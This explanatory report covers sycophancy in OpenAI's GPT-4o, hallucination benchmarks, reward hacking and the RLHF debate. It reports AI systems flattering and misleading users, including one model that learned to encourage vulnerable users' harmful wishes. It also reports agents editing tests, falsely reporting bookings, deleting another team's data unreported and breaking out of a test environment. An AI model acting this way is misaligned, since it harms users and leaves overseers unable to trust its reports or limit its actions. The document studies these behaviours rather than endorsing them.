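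| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Supporting a harmful wish, such as drug use | Encourage it and stop mentioning the consequences |
| Booking help, with a faulty booking tool | Not mentioning the fault | Claim the booking had gone through, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | The user going ahead and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
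| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree even with extreme views |

The starting model was already sycophantic on political questions, but it rarely showed the other behaviours listed in the last column. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

Most people would not rate a therapist highly for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Vulnerable users, whose background suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging their harmful wishes. The others were independent and rewarded sound advice. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result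 also held when the background did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

Even such a small group can make a harmful model score higher. Suppose the 2 per cent of users who are vulnerable always give a thumbs-up to encouragement, and everyone else always gives one to sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets a thumbs-up 98 per cent of the time, and one that encourages everyone gets one 2 per cent of the time. A model that adapts to each user gets one every time. In an A/B test, this harmful model would score two points higher than the one that gives everyone sound advice. A reviewer who read 100 conversations at random would find about two bad ones, and might take them for ordinary errors.

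Paid labellers are harder to exploit in this way. A model usually has no information about the labeller who will judge an answer, so it can learn only what pleases labellers on average. Users reveal a lot about themselves as they talk, and a chatbot with a memory can also draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI's April update changed the use of feedback and the memory at the same time. The company said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

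Standard tests mostly failed to detect the trained models' harmful behaviour. Scores on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and on a toxicity test often did not change, and when 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, they no longer differed from the starting model's. Adding safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to steer people away from making them.

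Real users might behave differently, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the risky-advice setting was unrealistic. The ratings were also the model's only reward, whereas OpenAI combined its click signal with others. The experiment therefore doesn't estimate how often a commercial model does this. Its strongest evidence is about testing, because a company that checks only averages would miss the behaviour.

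### Launch tests and later models

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would stop a launch over problems with personality, deception and similar behavior, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add a trial stage for volunteers and test for sycophancy before release. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so cost and difficulty don't explain why OpenAI's launch process still lacked one three years later.

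The tests gave their first public results with GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company had models answer a fixed set of messages resembling real conversations, and scored the answers for sycophancy:

| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) | Reduction from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5 main model | 0.052 | 64% |
| GPT-5 thinking model | 0.040 | 72% |

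Early A/B tests on a random sample of real answers also found sycophancy less common with GPT-5's main model than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. OpenAI did not publish the rates themselves, so readers cannot tell how common sycophantic answers still were.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward during GPT-5's training. This shows that reward training could reduce the sycophancy it had caused, once someone measured it. But it makes the fixed test weaker evidence, because the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scorer detects. The real conversations are a somewhat better check, although OpenAI does not say whether it used a different scorer for them.

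Anthropic reported a similar fall. According to a 2026 assessment of the two companies' announcements, published on GitHub, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70 to 85 per cent lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. Each company used its own test, so the figures do not show whose models flatter less.

Most outside evidence on GPT-5 concerns mental health. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems and giving relevant advice. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory, told the New York Times that GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Flattery that builds up over weeks would likewise be hard to find by testing single answers.

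That autumn, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to GPT-5. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that, by the company's own measure, the update cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI also began to test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, published in 2026, included mental health evaluations for an update to an existing model, along with the company's first evaluations specific to users under 18.

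### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many customers objected when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025. A Reddit post calling the change a bait-and-switch received 10,000 upvotes. Its writer said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had "felt... human", according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Altman quickly promised to bring GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

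The company then adjusted GPT-5 too. A thread on its user forum, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, quotes the announcement that GPT-5 would become "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question". OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. This may well be true, since Cheng and colleagues' experiments showed that a model can be warm without endorsing what the user says. OpenAI changed the model's personality to please customers and used its new tests to check whether flattery had returned.

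Four employees with access to the company's Slack told the New York Times that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October because of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Turley wrote that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. That month Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could allow ChatGPT to be more of a friend again. Customers can now choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid".

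The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman called for "better use of user signals" in another internal message. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* interpreted this as a return to optimising for engagement, even if that meant more flattery, but the phrase is too vague to show that. The April failure came from giving these signals too much weight. OpenAI could give them less, or use them only to find answers that need a closer look.

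OpenAI also seems to have hesitated earlier over a measure that might have reduced use. In a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed. The company took up the suggestion only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

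OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) publicly justified this by saying that its newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that the company had also struggled to contain the model's potential for harm.

The 0.1 per cent understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because only customers who paid at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to find it in a submenu for every new chat. Even so, the share could amount to hundreds of thousands of people. More than 20,000 signed petitions about the retirement, and Fortune (2026) quoted a user who wrote on X that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. Outside developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API.

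### The lawsuits

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a teenager in California who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

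More lawsuits followed in November. Michigan Public (2026) reported on people who had spent hours talking with chatbots that continually affirmed them. Most of the stories involved ChatGPT, but some involved Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. By February 2026 a California judge had ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI be consolidated. The cases involve users who killed themselves, attempted suicide or had breakdowns, and at least one who killed another person.

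The victims' lawyers and support groups say that GPT-4o put engagement ahead of safety. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* (Dupré, 2026) also puts the model's sycophancy at the centre of the cases. These are allegations, and they concern GPT-4o over many months more than the few days HH was in use. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was still improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. The lawyers say their lawsuits pushed the company to act, while OpenAI gave low use as its reason for retiring the model. Both pressures existed by then, and the published evidence does not show which mattered more.

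### Was it a success for fast feedback?

The rollback can be read as an example of fast feedback working. OpenAI learned within two days that users disliked HH and replaced it about two days after that. It published an unusually frank account of the failure, and about three months later released a model that scored roughly two-thirds lower for sycophancy. Few faults in software used by 500 million people a week get such a quick response. Commercial pressure helped, because the complaints came from customers the company wanted to keep.

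OpenAI withdrew the update because of public ridicule. Its offline scores and A/B tests, the quick measures it had designed to judge such changes, had favoured it. The company went back to GG, an earlier version that flattered people less obviously, and kept it in service. Customers next forced OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, which was a move back towards flattery.

Harm to a small group took longer to notice. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. It did so after GPT-5's release, and estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them may have been ill regardless of what the chatbot told them. At the same rate, an A/B test with 10,000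 people in each group would have about seven cases per group. If a new version doubled the rate, the difference would be too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

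## On the same budgets, did progress follow what could be checked?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each use the same staff, chips and training methods to work on many goals. If cheap checking drives progress, the goals they can check quickly should have advanced further. Mathematical answers are easier to check than everyday helpfulness, and admissions of ignorance are harder. The companies don't publish how they divide their budgets, so this comparison holds the company and its methods constant but not its spending on each goal.

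### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A judge who compares one of those dates with "I don't know" can't tell which answer is better without looking up the birthday.

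Preference training has reduced the errors that judges can recognise. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO made models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which an educated judge will often spot. InstructGPT's rate of making things up halved on tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text. Contractors could check those answers against the text, but a judge has no such source for a stranger's birthday.

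The paper, most of whose researchers work at OpenAI, focuses on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 30 per cent sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns nothing, so always guessing gives the best expected score. The table shows how penalties for wrong answers change this. Declining earns zero in every column.

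| Model's confidence in its answer | Average score, no penalty | Average score, wrong answer costs 1 | Average score, wrong answer costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.50 |

If a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 points for 75 per cent (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90 per cent.

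Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers against a rubric, and the rubric's wording suggests that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer containing invented facts.

They conclude that one more hallucination test won't solve the problem. They compare hallucination with the habit of starting answers with "Certainly", which a developer can measure and train away without affecting any other score. Training a model to decline when unsure, however, lowers its score on nearly every other test the developer reports. They therefore want the instructions for well-known tests to include a confidence threshold, and the scoring to penalise mistakes accordingly.

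### From GPT-4 to AA-Omniscience

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, showed that the base model was close to this ideal on multiple-choice exam questions and that post-training made its calibration worse, though post-training also made the model far more useful.

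In October 2024 OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that each have one correct answer, so that a language model can mark the responses. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 1 per cent of the questions and got about 61 per cent wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35 per cent and got 36 per cent wrong. The models were generally overconfident when asked how sure they were of their answers.

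From then on, any developer could measure guessing in minutes. OpenAI's o4-mini, released six months later, still declined only 1 per cent of the questions, and got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The small reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, released in August 2025, declined 52 per cent, and got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. OpenAI used the pair to illustrate Kalai and colleagues' argument. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many mistakes.

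Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, then built a larger test around the same idea. Its *AA-Omniscience* (2025) has 6,000 difficult questions from law, health, business, software and other fields. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero. The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a hallucination rate of 50 per cent, although it got only a fifth of the questions wrong.

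When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13 on a scale from −100 to 100, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

### A year with a cheap test

The table shows the hallucination rates of three companies' models over the next year. Artificial Analysis replaced some of the questions in October 2026, so the last column is not strictly comparable with the others.

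| Company | November 2025 | September 2026 | October–November 2026, revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: roughly 80% or more | GPT-6 Astra: 51% | GPT-6 Astra: 50%; GPT-6.2 Astra: 59% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: roughly 80% or more | Gemini 4 Argon: 15% | Gemini 4 Argon: 4%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 11% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus: 48% | – | Claude Opus 5.5: 50% |

The September figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and the later ones from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google cut its rate sharply. OpenAI's fell by over a third, then rose again with its next model. Anthropic began the year well ahead of both and ended it where it started.

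Anthropic's models did improve in another way, by answering more questions correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus had a net score of 4.8, which, combined with its hallucination rate, implies that it got about 36 per cent of the questions right and 31 per cent wrong. By the same arithmetic, Claude Opus 5.5 got about 65 per cent right and 17 per cent wrong. Its users therefore get far fewer false answers, but when it can't answer correctly, it is as likely to guess as Claude 4.1 Opus was.

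The same is largely true of the best scores overall. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 43. If GPT-6 Astra had guessed as often as GPT-5, its score would have been about 33. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13, so roughly 20 points of the 30-point gap came from knowing more and 10 from guessing less often.

A model that guesses less also gets fewer questions right, since some guesses are correct. Argon answered 50 per cent of the questions correctly, 5 points below Google's previous large model and 13 below GPT-6 Astra, but its net score of 42 was almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's. Carbon, which Google released a month later, had more knowledge and guessed more, and its net score of 54 was the highest on the revised test. A low hallucination rate by itself proves little, since the lowest in September, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B,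 a model small enough to run on a phone.

Developers don't seem to have gained by training on the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis had published. Across 86 models, net scores on those questions and on the ones it kept private differed by an average of 0.2 points.

Progress looks faster on OpenAI's own figures, but they are less stable. Fortune (2026) found that early versions of the company's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave hallucination rates of 4.2 per cent for Astra and 12.2 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, a fall of about two-thirds. A later version gave 2 and 9.4 per cent, a fall of nearly four-fifths. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Its 2 per cent is far below the 50 per cent on Artificial Analysis' measure, presumably because OpenAI used easier questions and counted differently.

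A cheap test may have sped up Google's progress, though the company has not explained how it made Argon so cautious. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the test was evidently not enough. By contrast, OpenAI cut sycophancy by about two-thirds in its first major model after it began testing for it. Flattery earns nothing on a mathematics or coding test, so OpenAI could remove it, like the habit of writing "Certainly", without losing points on other tests. Guessing does earn points on other tests, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account.

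The incentives have begun to change. Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 10 per cent of its overall model ranking on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 per cent on avoiding hallucination. If the second part is 100 minus the hallucination rate, cutting the rate from 50 to 11 per cent adds about 2 points, which is more than the one-point lead that put Carbon first in October. Another of the firm's tests, described in *Decision Index v2.1*, uses questions from Humanity's Last Exam but adds an option to decline to answer. The exam is one of the nine tests that had given no credit for declining. But a model can still rise in the overall ranking while hallucinating more, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it gained 5 points and its hallucination rate rose by 9.

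### Training on answers a program can mark

By contrast, a program can mark answers in mathematics and code at almost no cost and without regard to style. The Allen Institute for AI coined the name for training on verifiable rewards in its Tülu 3 paper of November 2024. In that paper, the method added about three points to the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

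Two months later, DeepSeek took the method much further with an experimental model called R1-Zero, which it trained from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 without demonstrations or preference pairs. The model wrote a group of solutions to each problem, and a program rewarded those with the right final answer, plus a little for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The algorithm then compared each solution's reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Training makes the words of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. If the solutions to a problem are all right or all wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

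On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, R1-Zero's success rate rose from 15.6 per cent to over 70 per cent during training. Nobody had shown it how to reason at length, but its solutions grew longer and it began to go back and correct itself. DeepSeek didn't use learned reward models at this stage because a language model can learn to exploit their mistakes, and because training them takes extra computing.

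That choice explains much of the method's success. Developers who train against a reward model have to stop early to avoid over-optimisation. A correct answer to a sum stays correct however hard the model trains for it, so further training keeps improving the model for much longer. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of turning its base model into R1 at $294,000. That is less than Lambert's example of a small contract for human comparisons, although the base model had cost millions.

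The approach has since become standard. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra partly to reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers. When the model did not know an answer, it guessed about half of the time. With one budget and one training programme, OpenAI had come close to a perfect score on a very hard mathematics test but was still in the middle of the scale on admitting ignorance.

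### Rubrics and environments

Most paid work has no answer key that a program could mark it against. A legal memo or a financial model, for example, can be good in several ways. Rubrics and training environments extend automatic marking to such work, and laboratories moved their spending towards them in 2025 and 2026. Data vendors said demand was highest for work that was both checkable and economically valuable. Software, finance and law fit that description better than poetry or friendly conversation.

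A program can check whether a model corrected a customer's address in a simulated sales database. A rubric for a legal memo might require it to name the right statute, note the filing deadline and warn the client about a conflicting ruling. An LLM judge can check each requirement separately more easily than it can decide which of two memos is better, and the developer can apply an expert's rubric to any number of answers.

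A rubric can miss errors that the expert who wrote it didn't anticipate. Artificial Analysis runs a legal test built by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. Its revised version checks every document against the source material and gives no credit to work that contains a significant hallucination, even if the work meets every criterion in the rubric. That rule would be unnecessary if rubrics reliably caught hallucinations.

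Rubrics can also miss what a reader would see immediately. AA-Briefcase, another of the firm's tests, measures how well models produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Argon met 65 per cent of the rubric criteria, the highest share Artificial Analysis had recorded, but scored only 1308 on the firm's Elo scale for how the work was presented. Four weeks later Carbon scored 1598, a gap that implies judges would prefer the look of Carbon's work about 84 per cent of the time. Google improved the look of its models' work very quickly once it chose to, as one would expect of a quality that anyone can judge in seconds.

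Preference data is still used for qualities like layout, tone, length, humour and an assistant's personality, which have no answer key. A rubric for them tends to turn into a list of somebody's preferences. The Olmo 3 team used preference pairs to make answers shorter, and DeepSeek refined R1 with preference reward models after finding that R1-Zero's writing was hard to read and often mixed languages. Comparisons are also still used in evaluation. On AA-3D, a test in which models build interactive scenes, human graders vote on pairs.

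Models trained heavily on automatic rewards may need this polish more. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2, Altman wrote that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported that most feedback was negative and that the model seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. Artificial Analysis found a similar problem when it tested models on questions about code. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol dropped 14 points because it left out key facts more often than its predecessor. These are early impressions of one release, but they match what a developer would expect from optimising for results that a program can check.

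### Cheating on automatic tests

A model can sometimes pass an automatic test without doing the work the test is meant to check. A coding model may edit the tests so that they pass, or write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is over-optimisation against a program instead of a human judge.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. These are some of the rates:

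| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's broad definition covers both tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. A program that only measured free space would have given the run full marks.

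OpenAI's models cheated least and guessed most, while Google's Gemini 4 family guessed least and cheated more. So honesty does not seem to be a single quality that all developers improve at the same rate. OpenAI had a particular reason to work on cheating. InternetUA (2026) reports that in July 2026 some of its agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra, released that September, never did.

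This is the clearest case of rapid progress after someone built a test, although the same company wrote the test and trained the model. Gray Swan's low rates for the next OpenAI models are outside evidence of that progress. There is still reason for caution, because 25 scenarios can cover only a small part of what people ask agents to do, and Mowshowitz still found GPT-6.2 Astra prone to reward hacking and to widening its own task.

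Other work suggests that cheating depends heavily on circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before any agent could have copied another. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent of agents cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34 per cent cheated. A model that rarely cheats when working alone may therefore cheat much more in a team.

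*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's own capability tests. AISI considers this a problem for evaluators as well, because a model that finds the answer online may appear to have a skill it lacks. CyberScoop reported that more capable models were not more likely to cheat, and that the researchers blamed training techniques. The models called the rule-breaking wrong less than half the time when a user challenged them about it.

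Detecting cheating usually takes a person or an LLM judge, and both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants known loopholes in a set of programming and system tasks, so that a program can easily detect when an agent uses one. This method only catches the use of loopholes that someone thought to plant, and models keep finding new ones.

### Harder, or less wanted?

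Models may have improved less at admitting ignorance than at mathematics because it is harder, regardless of how easily it can be checked. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argued that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate at some rate even under ideal conditions. Many facts follow no pattern, and a model can't reliably tell a fact that appeared only once in its training text from a plausible invention. For example, Kalai and colleagues say that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

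But this limit applies to base models, which have to give an answer. A post-trained model can decline, and Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is right. Argon's rate of 4 per cent shows that a leading developer can get a model to decline. It is harder to do this without losing answers that would have been correct, and Carbon's results suggest that Google made progress on that too. Difficulty therefore explains some of the slow progress before 2026, but much less of the difference between Google's 4 per cent and OpenAI's 59.

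Buyers may also want it less. Artificial Analysis notes that an attempt that may fail is often useful, for instance when writing new software, because the programmer will soon find out whether it works. Coding also earns AI companies a great deal of money, so either demand or checkability could explain its rapid progress. Competition mathematics is a better test of the two explanations, because few customers pay for it and models still improved enormously at it. Even there, laboratories had some commercial motive, since they hoped that skill at mathematics would carry over to other reasoning and they advertised the scores.

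For factual questions, demand for accuracy is weak partly because customers often don't check the answers. A customer who gets a confident wrong date and never looks it up has no reason to complain or switch to a more cautious model. Customers demand more accuracy when other people check their work. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited invented cases, and Harvey, whose customers are lawyers, helped write the rule that gives no credit to work with a significant hallucination.

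## Does better preference training count as progress on alignment?

Preference training has made assistants far more useful, and OpenAI reduced flattery and cheating in its models once it had tests for them. If alignment means that a chat assistant does roughly what its user wants, this is progress. But many alignment researchers worry most about systems too capable for people to check, and a model that pleases its judges more often may be no safer once people can't check its work. Paul Christiano, who led the early work on RLHF, defends it but warns against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment.

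### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

Two months after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano (2023) explained in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* why he had worked on RLHF. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions by how much they liked the likely consequences, and to train it to act in ways they rated highly. He expected the basic version to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge, and because a system might behave well in training and later turn on its overseers too fast for anyone to respond.

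He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI help the judges. Before 2017, though, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they were not interested in how it might fail later. He worked on RLHF partly to change their minds. He considered using feedback generated by a formula, but his manager at OpenAI, Dario Amodei (now Anthropic's chief executive), persuaded him that feedback from people would be more convincing.

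Christiano thinks the work on RLHF was worthwhile for several reasons. It is hard to interest people in how RLHF might fail before anyone has built it. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate before a human judge, need the same components, especially a way to learn a reward from a limited number of human judgements. Building the system also showed which worries were real. In his view, much earlier alignment research was necessary only if learning from people took an impractical number of judgements, and a simulated robot had learned to do a backflip from 900.

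Later research supports Christiano's point about breakdowns, since Gao and colleagues could not have measured over-optimisation without a working reward model. Methods beyond RLHF have come more slowly. In the comments under his post, he admitted that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need.

He also wrote that improving RLHF does not automatically count as alignment research, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He was most interested in training models to answer correctly when human judges can't easily check the answer, preventing rare but very costly failures, and fixing cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers. Making answers shorter, warmer or better formatted raises win rates but would not meet this standard.

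### How much did RLHF speed up AI?

Some people who worry about AI think RLHF did harm by making models profitable, which sped up the arrival of dangerous ones. Christiano replied in his post that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", since imitation worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum where the post appeared, disagreed strongly in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success because he saw it as the only substantial difference from GPT-3.

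Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the public and made it easy to try, and few people had noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He thought that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would have noticed the improvement by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

The timing gives his view some support. OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for developers ten months before ChatGPT, and no comparable boom followed. Zephyr's results also fit his view, since imitation alone took it most of the way to its final score.

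Habryka's best evidence came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which became notorious in February 2023 for aggressive replies. If Microsoft had trained Sydney by imitation, as one well-informed commenter guessed, then it showed that imitation could not produce a product fit to sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the imitation badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained without RLHF did not. A third suggestion, which reconciles much of this, is that RLHF may improve good answers only modestly but do more to prevent bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about its worst answers, which an average win rate hardly reflects.

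The two men then put numbers on their disagreement. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, that it could vary by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products took off. That leaves $50 billion to $125 billion, of which $10 billion is 8 to 20 per cent. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting investment so broadly, and on that definition he was probably happy to accept the $10 billion. They still disagreed about its effect:

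| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause of ChatGPT's success | Chat format, easy access and unnoticed progress | RLHF, for at least half of the effect |
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | About 2–5% of a year's total | About $10 billion, later raised by half |
| Effect of each extra dollar | Not treated as unusual | Perhaps 3–5 times that of average AI spending |
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

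Multiplying Christiano's range by Habryka's factor of three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, which includes all of Habryka's range. So most of the gap between their estimates could come from one guess about how much of the new money went directly into building more general AI. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

Both ranges are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF's share would be smaller. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language-model training, caused a speed-up of a few tenths of a per cent, or a few days. All these figures are rough. Another commenter doubted that the large technology companies could spend so much so quickly, and guessed that they would spend about $50 billion in total.

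Whether companies would have developed RLHF unprompted matters more than the exact number of weeks. Christiano was sure they would have. Metacast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* credits Schulman with leading ChatGPT's creation. Christiano argued that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning who wanted to make useful things, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety and might have listened to a forceful argument against RLHF. He wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations with no ties to the alignment researchers at OpenAI. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind was hardly independent either, since its researchers had helped develop the method.

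Habryka also pointed out that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without any other capabilities laboratory building its own version. The gap was about two and a half years, which strengthens his point. Meta, DeepSeek and others adopted RLHF later, but by then ChatGPT had shown that it could sell. Companies would probably have reached the method eventually, though the evidence doesn't show how soon. Anyone selling a chatbot soon finds that it ignores instructions, and judging its answers is an obvious way to correct that.

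Christiano also replied that, even if Habryka is right about the money, holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate what models could do, and spending would have risen more abruptly once they found out. He would prefer the first training runs for transformative AI to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because that would leave less room for a sudden jump. He also expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous kind. The strength of this argument depends on how well people use that time.

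### Which problems can better RLHF fix?

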